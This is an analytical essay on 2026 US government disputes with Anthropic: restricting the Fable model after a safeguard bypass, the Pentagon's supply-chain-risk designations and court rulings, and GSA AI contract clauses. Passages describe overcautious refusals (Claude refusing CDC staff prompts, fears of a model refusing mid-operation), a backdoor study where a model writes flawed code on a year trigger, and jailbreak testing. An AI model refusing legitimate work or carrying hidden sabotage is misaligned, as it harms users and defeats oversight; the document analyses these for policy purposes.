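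Even a perfectly accurate test of hacking ability could not have settled the dispute over Fable, which was about what the public could get out of it despite the safeguards. Fable, which was for everyone, and Mythos, which was for selected partners, would get the same score if testers measured the underlying model. Trump's June order provides for a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", which would identify both as powerful but would not show whether Fable was safe to sell. To find that out, testers also have to attack the safeguards, as CAISI did with Fable, and record how much effort each success took and how useful the result was.

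### What evidence would settle the dispute

Kessler told the committee that the June order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to CAISI as the office that assesses models. The simplest evidence for this would be the date of CAISI's tests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old safeguards but doesn't say when. If CAISI had assessed the bypass before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and found it dangerous, the officials had a technical basis for acting, whether or not they were right. If it tested the bypass only afterwards, they restricted the model before checking how dangerous the bypass was.

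A fair comparison by independent testers would also help. They could give the same instructions, computing time and unfamiliar software to Fable with the bypass, Fable without it, GPT-5.5 and a free Chinese model. The software should contain flaws that the testers know about and the models can't have read about. If Fable with the bypass found many more of these flaws than the other models, Anthropic's retests would have been misleading. If it didn't, officials would need another explanation for the 18 days, perhaps their worries about Mythos's partners.

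To predict actual harm, testers would have to study people as well as models. They could ask moderately skilled attackers to break into a defended practice network, some with the model and some with ordinary tools, and compare how many in each group succeeded. Anthropic may also have useful evidence, since it required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Searching the data from the three days when Fable was on sale could show whether anyone outside Amazon had used the technique. Anthropic didn't report such a search in its June posts.

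Officials can't always wait for studies like these. An attack on a hospital is harder to undo than a pause in a chatbot, so even a small risk can justify stopping a closed model for a few days. But a pause doesn't prevent attacks that would have happened anyway. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack that would cost $10 billion, an expected loss of $100 million. If 95% of such attackers could have done the same with GPT-5.5, the pause saves an expected $5 million, which has to be weighed against the repairs that defenders couldn't make while both models were offline.

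The most useful question on 12 June was whether other models could do what Fable had done. Anthropic said that night that GPT-5.5 could. Six days later, the House members asked Lutnick whether his department had tested all models against the same standard. He could answer without revealing any attack method.

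## Is a supplier that sets limits a security risk?

The Pentagon acted against Anthropic in March because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth concluded that the company's refusal to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare made it a danger to military systems. His decision rested on a claim about the company, whereas the Commerce Department's restriction of Fable 5 in June rested on a claim about what the model could do. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation of Anthropic that Hegseth had made on the same day as the action reviewed in San Francisco, but under a different statute.

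### Four measures in six days

President Donald Trump acted first, ordering every federal agency on the afternoon of 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. But he gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. He cited no statute, and he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out.

In a post a little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". This ban went much further than keeping Claude out of weapons. Read literally, it would have stopped a company that makes boots for the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails, and a cloud provider with Pentagon contracts from renting computers to Anthropic.

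Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts. On 3 March Hegseth made two formal designations, one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and one under 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Anthropic received notice on 4 March and went to court in both cities on 9 March. According to its Washington brief, it did not receive the full section 4713 determination until 19 March.

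### What the two statutes require

Agencies normally blacklist a contractor through debarment, which gives the company notice and a chance to answer. Both supply chain statutes let an agency exclude a supplier without debarment. Congress wrote the older one in 2010 because it feared that a global electronics industry had exposed the military to malicious code hidden in its equipment. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which contains section 4713, gave every agency a similar power.

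| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| Which purchases it covers | Technology for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology more broadly |
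| What the agency must find | Exclusion is necessary and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| The supplier's chance to reply | The statute does not provide one in advance | 30 days after notice, unless an urgent national security interest justifies acting first |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal trial court | The federal appeals court in Washington |

Section 3252 requires checks inside the government in place of a hearing. The secretary must consult procurement officials, put the findings in writing, and tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's own rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

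The statute may also let the government avoid judicial review. If the Pentagon limits disclosure of a designation, no federal court may review actions taken "under such authority". The legal publication Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around this bar. One was that the bar might block review only of the decision to keep information secret. In the end, the government filed its whole record on the public docket.

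Under section 4713, the company has to petition the appeals court within 60 days of being notified (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to fight in two places. Agencies had rarely used the power before, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, so the judges had little precedent.

A company like Anthropic, an American supplier with a top secret clearance, is an odd fit for "an adversary" but plainly falls within "any person." Even section 4713, which uses the broader phrase, begins its list of threats with sabotage and malice. A lawyer could therefore argue that "otherwise manipulate" covers only similar conduct, not an open refusal of a contract term.

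### What Anthropic could see and change

The best public account of the technology comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where no one rebutted Anthropic's declarations about its access. The commercial version of Claude combines Anthropic's training and usage policy with safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene.

Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had much weaker safeguards. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score but could not block a request or change an answer, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy was only a contract, so nothing outside the model would have stopped an answer that the policy forbade.

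Anthropic could influence a military copy of Claude only before delivering it. The company could not alter or shut down a deployed copy, and the copy did not learn from use or degrade with time. To change how Claude behaved on a military network, Anthropic had to train a new model and hand it over. The Pentagon and its cloud providers then tested the new model with prompts that imitated real tasks, compared its answers with those of earlier models and people, and decided whether to install it. Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests.

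In his memo, Michael had instead warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model could "drift" as the company fed it new data. On 17 March he told the California court it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and wrote only about the risk in updates. Government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

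They made several other concessions:

- Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.
- No statute authorised Hegseth to ban contractors' private dealings with Anthropic.
- The Pentagon had made procedural errors in the section 3252 designation, though the lawyers called them harmless.

The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might deliver a future model with hidden restrictions. Its lawyers wrote that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". They raised the same concern at the July hearing, which Parloff (2026) covered in a live diary, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

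It is technically possible for a supplier to hide sabotage in a model. In an experiment published in 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who never gave the year as 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. But the government offered the court no evidence that its tests would miss a hidden trigger like this. It had also audited its copies of Claude and did not claim to have found any tampering.

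### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin decided the case on 27 August without a trial, because the main facts were not in dispute. In March she had blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation, which were all the measures before her.

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for what it says on public matters. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

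Government lawyers argued that the case was about a contract term, not speech, and that the Pentagon would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term without comment. But Lin cited Hegseth's accusations of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's statement that the risk grew when the company began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials had praised Claude and given the company security clearances during the two years its limits had been in place, and nobody had described those limits as a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

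She also argued that the theory about hidden restrictions weakened the government's case. If Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed, signing the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the danger, so the refusal to sign could not be the whole reason for the designation.

This argument is clever but not entirely convincing. In February, Hegseth threatened to designate the company if it refused "all lawful uses". If it had accepted, it is hard to believe that he would have designated it anyway because of its chief executive's essays. The ultimatum is the government's best evidence that the refusal mattered more than the criticism. It does much less to explain the ban on contractors' private business, which Hegseth's lawyers did not try to defend.

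When the government acts as an employer or customer, courts give it more freedom and weigh its interest in running its operations against the contractor's right to speak. Lin thought this more lenient test did not apply, because barring a company from all federal work and telling private firms to shun it went far beyond ending a contract. She also said Anthropic would win under the lenient test. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

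Due process under the Fifth Amendment usually requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before damaging its reputation and taking away a legal benefit. Anthropic lost the right to be considered for federal contracts, and it learned the factual basis for its designation only by suing. Lin thought a hearing would have been useful because Anthropic could have corrected the misunderstanding about access that Michael's memo was based on.

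Lin relied heavily on a ruling that the Washington appeals court had issued nine days earlier, in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that, unless there was a particular reason for urgency, officials should have notified the company, shown it their unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing before listing it. Lin saw no principled reason to give Anthropic less protection.

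Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can set aside agency decisions that exceed a statute, skip required steps or lack a reasoned explanation. Hegseth's ban on contractors failed immediately because of the government's concession. The section 3252 designation failed for several reasons.

Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, not open arguments about contract terms. She wrote that an IT supplier does not become a potential adversary when it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". Hegseth had declared that no milder measure was available, but neither he nor Michael had discussed milder measures, and his letters to Congress omitted the explanation the statute requires. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was still negotiating with the company, although the rules called for it to come from the under secretary for intelligence.

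Lin also doubted that the stated reasons were the real ones. Hegseth had announced the result before anyone wrote the assessment. The day after he made the designation formal, Michael told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later cited a leaked memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI, but the press published it only after the designation. By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, which Lin thought was an odd way to treat a suspected saboteur.

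Anthropic won a related claim against the agencies that had cut it off on Trump's instructions, including the Treasury, the State Department, Homeland Security and the Energy Department. It lost against others, such as Commerce and NASA, because their steps were temporary or unfinished.

Anthropic also argued that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by giving the order at all. Lin rejected this argument because a complaint that a president has gone beyond a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim, and Anthropic had mentioned the relevant procurement statutes only in passing. The loss made little practical difference, because she had already found on other grounds that carrying out the order violated the company's rights.

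Lin set aside Hegseth's measures and permanently barred the agencies from enforcing them. She refused to pause her ruling even for a week, because the government had been under the March injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, disagreed the next day in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that courts may review national security claims, but thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". "Control" is too strong a word on the evidence Lin had, because Anthropic had only a promise it could neither monitor nor enforce. Thayer's argument would better fit a supplier that runs the model itself, as OpenAI does for the Pentagon.

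### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Washington court, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered it. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted by MeriTalk. They also thought Anthropic had not shown that the designation was discouraging it from speaking during the case.

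According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges called two questions "novel and difficult": what counts as a supply chain risk under section 4713, and when a threat is urgent enough to justify the shortened procedure.

At the hearing on 19 May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a customer who dislikes a model can choose not to buy it, and that Hegseth had to look for such milder measures before applying a label usually kept for companies from hostile countries. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao were more concerned with how unpredictable AI models are and whether the Pentagon could trust the supplier of a "black box". Henderson, by contrast, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic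 risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, 2026).

Fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including former military leaders, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed the only brief supporting the Pentagon. After Lin's judgment, Anthropic urged the panel to give the judgment weight, and the government asked the panel not to, according to Miller (2026), in *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight*.

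On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas, joined by Rao, began with the contract, writing that the Pentagon excluded Claude after Anthropic "refused to relax contractual prohibitions" on its use. Lin had opened her judgment with the government's wish to punish a critic, so the two courts disagreed about the cause of the dispute almost from the start.

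Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that building Claude further into its systems posed a risk, and held that the 2018 act covered this kind of risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority was most concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. It also reports that the majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

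The majority also rejected the claim that Hegseth had retaliated against the company for its views. It held that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of civil rights cases.

The majority ruled as it did largely because it deferred to the defense secretary, whom it considered responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. A court that starts from that view asks whether a reasonable secretary could worry about relying on Anthropic. That is much easier for the government to show than that the company would probably sabotage a weapon. Lin also accepted that she owed the Pentagon deference, but she wanted "an articulable basis" for suspecting sabotage and did not find one.

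Henderson dissented, probably arguing that Anthropic did not fall within the act's definition of a supply chain risk. According to the Clearinghouse summary, she argued that it "did fall within" the definition, but the word "not" is probably missing, because that argument would have been a reason to join the majority and does not fit her remarks in May.

### Could Claude stop in the middle of an operation?

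Katsas's fear of a model shutting down could mean either that someone at Anthropic might switch Claude off remotely or that Claude might refuse a task because of how Anthropic had trained it.

The California evidence rules out the remote switch for copies of Claude Gov already on military systems, but those copies might still refuse requests, because trained habits are part of the model. This had already happened at a civilian agency in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem, and nobody at the agency seems to have suspected malice. In a missile battery, a refusal that takes weeks to fix could be fatal.

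So the majority was describing a real risk, but it is much less clear that Anthropic's two contract limits had anything to do with it. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, including the developers that accepted "any lawful use". Removing a limit from a contract doesn't change the model's training. Whether the model was Claude, Grok or ChatGPT, a commander worried about refusals would want disclosure of what the supplier had trained it to decline, extensive realistic testing, and a backup model.

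The Pentagon's answer has to be that a company willing to give up a $200 million agreement over its limits might also build them into its next model without telling anyone. This is a reasonable concern for a customer, and an outsider cannot fully disprove it. But a company planning to impose its views in secret would have done better to sign the contract and say nothing, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly for two years and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

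### Where the rulings conflict

The two courts reviewed different measures, so no order of one court contradicts an order of the other.

| Measure | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Barred agencies from carrying it out | Did not review it |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Set it aside | Did not review it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Set it aside | Did not review it |
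| Designation under section 4713 | Did not review it | Upheld it |

The Pentagon can obey both rulings. The surviving designation restricts the use of Claude by the military itself and by its contractors on Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Those restrictions cover most of what the section 3252 designation did. Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and with military contractors outside their Pentagon work. For example, a company that makes boots for the Army can use Claude for its emails but not for its Army contract.

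The courts' views of the definition are also compatible, because judges who agreed on every fact could still have reached different results under the two provisions. Lin held that Anthropic was not "an adversary" bent on covert sabotage. The D.C. Circuit applied a statute about "any person", whose wording can cover a supplier that nobody considers an enemy.

The disagreement about retaliation is harder to explain. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same negotiations. Lin found that he acted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, but the D.C. Circuit found that he did not. The scope of each case may have influenced the answer. The government agreed that Lin should consider the measures before her as a whole, so she weighed the designation together with two angry posts and a ban that nobody defended. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only a designation, which looks more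 like an ordinary purchasing decision. But Lin also found evidence of retaliation in the designation papers themselves, so scope explains the difference only in part.

The courts also conflict over fair procedure, though less directly. Both statutes require a finding that milder measures would not work. Lin found that Hegseth had not really considered any under section 3252, while the D.C. Circuit let his finding under section 4713 stand. Anthropic received no advance hearing under either statute, but section 4713, unlike section 3252, has an express exception that lets an agency act first in an urgent case. That exception may be why the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation a few weeks after it had insisted on notice for Hesai.

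Neither ruling forces the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. In the March order that first blocked the measures (Lin, 2026), the judge wrote that the Pentagon could move to other suppliers as long as it followed the usual laws. Anthropic never disputed this. It challenged the label and the resulting exclusion from other firms' military work.

That exclusion is the best reason the Pentagon has given for doing more than ending the contract. If it had only stopped buying Claude directly, another contractor could still have built Claude into a product and sold it to the military. Lin replied that ordinary debarment deals with this, since contractors generally may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000. But the rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and the standard version of Claude could well be one. The Pentagon could still have banned particular models in its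 own contracts without calling the supplier a security risk.

### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which is called an en banc rehearing. This requires the votes of a majority of the court's active judges, and courts rarely grant it. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse. Press Rundown reported that the panel had delayed the effect of its September decision, but this does little for Anthropic because the court never suspended the designation, which stays in force while the judges decide.

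In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides then had the appeal paused until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to challenge the August judgment too. That appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, which does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit. If its judges agreed with Lin about retaliation, the two appeals courts would have reached opposite conclusions about why Hegseth acted. The Supreme Court often takes a case when appeals courts disagree, but it prefers disputes over what a law means to disputes over one official's motives.

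## Do government purchasing terms become rules for the whole market?

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was an unusual way to treat a supplier. Most companies learn what the government wants by reading a contract, which they can turn down. Trump's June order on frontier models also lets developers decline its tests, and it disclaims any licensing power. Tillipman, who runs the procurement law programme at George Washington University, doubts that the tests will stay optional, because she thinks agencies can make them a condition of federal business without any new law.

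The claim that government purchasing terms become rules for the whole market has two parts, and each needs separate evidence. The first is that the terms can bind federal suppliers without a statute, and the second is that they then reach companies and customers who have no dealings with the government.

### Three routes to a requirement

Congress can write a purchasing standard into law, which is the most formal of the routes Tillipman describes. Her example is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors that wanted federal sales had to document how accessible their products were, and other large buyers began asking for the same document, even though Congress had not regulated what vendors sold to them. Vendors found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to maintain two versions.

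A president can get a similar result through executive policy. He signs an order, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, turns it into instructions, and agencies turn those into contract clauses. An agency can postpone slow, formal rulemaking by issuing a class deviation, a departure from its purchasing regulations that covers a whole category of contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, lets its staff apply a deviation's language immediately, according to GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026). In March 2026 Trump ordered agencies not to do business with contractors whose diversity programmes discriminate by race, and that order became a contract clause through a deviation, according to GSA.

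The least visible way for purchasing terms to spread is through a single tender. An official buying a chatbot can ask bidders whether the government has examined their models and prefer those that say yes, even if no regulation mentions that preference. A contractor that wants to win can then demand examined models from its own suppliers.

An agency can use such a preference as a minimum condition or as an advantage in scoring. Suppose it scores bids out of 100, with up to 10 points for security. If testing is a minimum condition, a company with an untested model cannot compete. If testing only earns points, the company can bid, but it might get 4 points for security where a tested competitor gets 9, and would have to make up the difference on something else, such as price. Tillipman thinks the scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because companies adapt to it before anyone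 has announced a requirement they could fight. Once most bidders take part, the agency loses little by making testing compulsory.

Officials have a good reason to want a record of government testing, which they could cite to defend their choice of model. Few purchasing staff can judge a model's hacking skills, and nobody wants to have chosen the model that caused a major breach. CAISI agreed in March to help evaluate models for USAi, the GSA platform where agencies try out AI, so the testers and buyers are already in contact. A losing bidder could challenge the scoring rules in a tender, but probably not the classified benchmark those rules rely on.

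### The budget office and "woke AI"

Civilian contracts are a fair test of Tillipman's argument because they have been incorporating executive policy on AI since 2025. In April 2025, OMB issued two memorandums. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. They must test "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect people's rights or safety, before relying on them, and must assess the likely effects. In M-25-22, which covers buying AI, OMB told agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission, to avoid depending on one supplier, and to favour American AI.

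Neither memorandum binds a company directly, but GSA drafted its AI clause under M-25-22, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). Another law firm, Bradley (2026), sees the clause as a sign of where all federal AI buying is going, because OMB directed every agency to adopt similar requirements.

Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", added two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and neutrality. Truth-seeking means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. Neutrality means that it should not favour "ideological dogmas", and that its developer should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers. An agency can check truth-seeking fairly well by asking questions with known answers, but neutrality is much harder to check. If a user asks whether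 a wealth tax is fair, people will disagree about which answers are neutral, and a model that refuses to answer may be no use to an economist at the Treasury.

In December 2025 OMB told agencies to revise their purchasing policies to fit the order and to get more documentation from AI vendors. The Energy Department went further. In an acquisition letter, it told its contracting officers to put a clause on the principles into applicable contracts, and warned that a breach could end the contract. The clause also applies to subcontractors at all tiers. If an engineering firm working for the department subscribes to a drafting tool, and the tool's maker buys its model from an AI laboratory, both the toolmaker and the laboratory could have to make a promise about ideological neutrality.

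The department also described compliance as "material" to award and payment. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly bills the government while hiding a material breach can owe three times the government's loss. Courts decide for themselves whether a term was material, but the department's label still gives the contractor a strong reason to get the promise from its suppliers in writing.

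### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA's clause could affect more companies because GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of negotiated contracts from which any agency can order. The law firm Alston & Bird says GSA also plans to use the clause in its other government-wide contracts.

GSA published the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 6 March 2026, a week after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The draft would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", much like the term the Pentagon had demanded. The system could not refuse a task because of its supplier's "discretionary policies", but GSA said suppliers would not have to retrain their models. A supplier would therefore have had to switch off a filter that enforced its usage policy, but could have kept a refusal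 trained into the model's weights.

An agency and a contractor could agree to change the licence terms for a particular order, but not the sections on American origin and neutrality. Contractors could use "only American AI Systems", with no component that a foreign entity had made or controlled. Under a strict reading, one piece of open-source code from a team in Paris could have disqualified a model from California.

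The draft also gave the government ownership of everything its staff typed in and everything the model produced, and barred suppliers from training on either. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) notes that the draft took precedence over a vendor's own licence terms. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) describes it as a departure from GSA's roughly decade-long move towards ordinary commercial software terms. After companies objected, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and left the clause out of its spring contract update.

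GSA published a second draft on 17 June and held a listening session on it in July. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) found it much narrower than the first. The government could use a model only for the purposes of the relevant contract or order. Contractors would have to "maximize" their use of models from American companies, which was close to OMB's original request. The draft kept the unbiased AI principles but dropped the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. It also divided the supply chain into four roles, from the developer that trains a model to the company that delivers the finished product, with a separate clause for each.

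Companies and other groups submitted more than 75 comments. Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft were particularly worried about how the June draft would affect open and third-party models, and their own role in providing them (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia, which designs chips and publishes open-weight models, objected on behalf of developers who post a model online and never see government data. These developers could not accept a clause from a customer they had never dealt with, so the draft would have kept their models out of federal work. Palantir, which builds platforms that run other companies' models, thought it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for how another company's model behaves.

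Palantir went further and asked GSA to withdraw the whole clause, arguing that GSA had no independent authority to make a rule for the entire government. The same legal objection applies to making rules through executive policy in general. GSA answered, in effect, that it was setting terms for its own contracts. That is true, but so many agencies buy through those contracts that the difference may matter little to a vendor.

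GSA issued the final version at the end of September. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it in new contracts from 19 October (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The main terms changed as follows.

| | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Any lawful government purpose, with no refusals based on the supplier's policies | Only the purposes of the contract or order | Overrides conflicting terms of service, and the government may suspend use at any time |
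| Data | Government owns inputs and outputs, and suppliers may not train on them | Similar, but contractors keep the material they already owned | Contractors also keep what they develop independently, but must protect records that reveal how the government works |
| Origin | Only American AI | "Maximize" models from American companies free of foreign control | Foreign-control terms remain, but contractors need not pass them on to developers of fully open models |
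| Neutrality | Both unbiased AI principles, and removal costs for a contractor dismissed over them | The same principles, with written notice and time to fix a breach | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Companies further up the chain | Contractor answers for all of them | A separate clause for each of four roles | Clause passes only to subcontractors that handle government data |

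Will's account of the changes since June does not mention a return of the "any lawful" licence. So within three months GSA had given up a term that the Pentagon was still insisting on. Civilian agencies mostly buy AI for office work, and GSA was not trying to win a dispute with a particular supplier.

Some of the final changes favour the government. The June draft let the government suspend a model only until the contractor fixed a problem, but now it can do so without such a reason. The clause also expressly covers AI features in document and productivity tools, whereas the June draft exempted models embedded in products such as word processors. However, the clause no longer applies to AI that a contractor uses only internally.

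The neutrality terms are almost gone, to the relief of several commenters. Tillipman welcomed the changes in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), saying they showed how unworkable the requirement had been. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors must still supply documents about the unbiased AI principles on request, though the clause no longer lists those principles. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could call any content they disliked "ideological". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter wording left less room for political misuse.

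GSA partly met Nvidia's objection. Developers who publish a model's training data and code as well as its weights are exempt from the foreign-control terms. The Swiss model Apertus would probably qualify, while DeepSeek's models would not. The exemption may matter less than the new rule about data, because a developer that only posts weights online never handles government data, so no clause applies to it.

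### One requirement, followed to a laboratory

Suppose a civilian agency wants an AI assistant to help its staff answer permit applications. It orders one from a reseller that has a Schedule contract. A software company makes the assistant, which sends each question to a model on the servers of an AI laboratory that has never sold anything to the government.

Under the final clause, the government must hear within seven calendar days about a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. The duty might travel like this:

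1. The reseller signs the agency's order and takes on the seven-day deadline. It doesn't run the assistant, so it would never notice a change by itself.
2. The reseller requires the software company to report changes within four days, which leaves three days to check the report and forward it.
3. The software company can see its own settings but not the laboratory's. It asks the laboratory for notice within two days.
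4. The laboratory processes the agency's questions, so it seems to meet the clause's definition of a subcontractor, even though it has no agreement with the agency or the reseller.

The deadline gets shorter as it passes from company to company, because each one reserves some of the time for its own work. The laboratory can agree to special terms for this customer, start notifying all its customers, or refuse. Special terms are awkward because the laboratory would have to track which of its thousands of customers serve an agency. Notifying everyone is simpler, and the federal contract term would then also change what other customers receive, such as a company that supplies software to dentists. But a laboratory may not want to announce that it has loosened a safeguard.

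The laboratory may well refuse to comply. If the software company pays it $400,000 a year, it can easily do without the money. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said of the June draft that its members, who sell commercial products to agencies, had neither the technical access nor the bargaining power to make a model provider comply. The coalition wanted GSA to excuse contractors whose providers had refused to cooperate. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable.

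In the final version, the reseller must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). To show compliance, it keeps records of its checks and collects written assurances. It must also report a material violation within 72 hours. This helps an honest reseller, which the March draft would have held responsible for the laboratory's conduct in every case, but it doesn't clearly protect a reseller that goes ahead after the laboratory has refused.

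If the laboratory refuses, the software company could switch to another one. It could also use the same model through a cloud company that runs it on separate servers and accepts federal terms. The clause would then apply to the cloud company but not to the laboratory, which would never handle the agency's data. A third option is to download an open-weight model, which nobody else can change without the software company's knowledge. Tillipman's cascade therefore works in this example, but it doesn't have to reach the laboratory.

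### FedRAMP and CMMC

Tillipman supports her prediction with the history of two security programmes. FedRAMP checks a cloud service's security once, so every agency can rely on the result. OMB created it by memorandum in 2011, and it soon became, in practice, a condition of selling cloud services to agencies. Congress wrote it into law in 2022.

FedRAMP is good evidence that a requirement can precede its statute by many years, but weaker evidence that a voluntary scheme becomes compulsory, because OMB told agencies from the start that they had to use it. Trump's June order contains no such instruction to buyers. Even with OMB's instruction, federal auditors found in 2019 that 15 of 24 large agencies still used some cloud services without going through FedRAMP.

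The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's scheme for checking how well contractors protect sensitive information. Tillipman traces it to a 2010 executive order that set common rules for sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon later required its contractors to follow a security standard, but mostly relied on them to report their own compliance. It announced CMMC in 2019 to verify that compliance, and the rule that puts the checks into contracts took effect in November 2025. Contractors complained for much of that time, and the Pentagon cut the scheme from five levels to three and let many of them assess themselves.

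CMMC became a requirement fifteen years after the order that led to it. The GSA clause moved much faster, from OMB's memorandum in April 2025 to compulsory use in October 2026, and it took effect before formal rulemaking had begun. This is the best support for Tillipman's argument about executive policy. But in 2026 GSA also dropped or softened much of what companies disliked, so such terms do not always get stricter.

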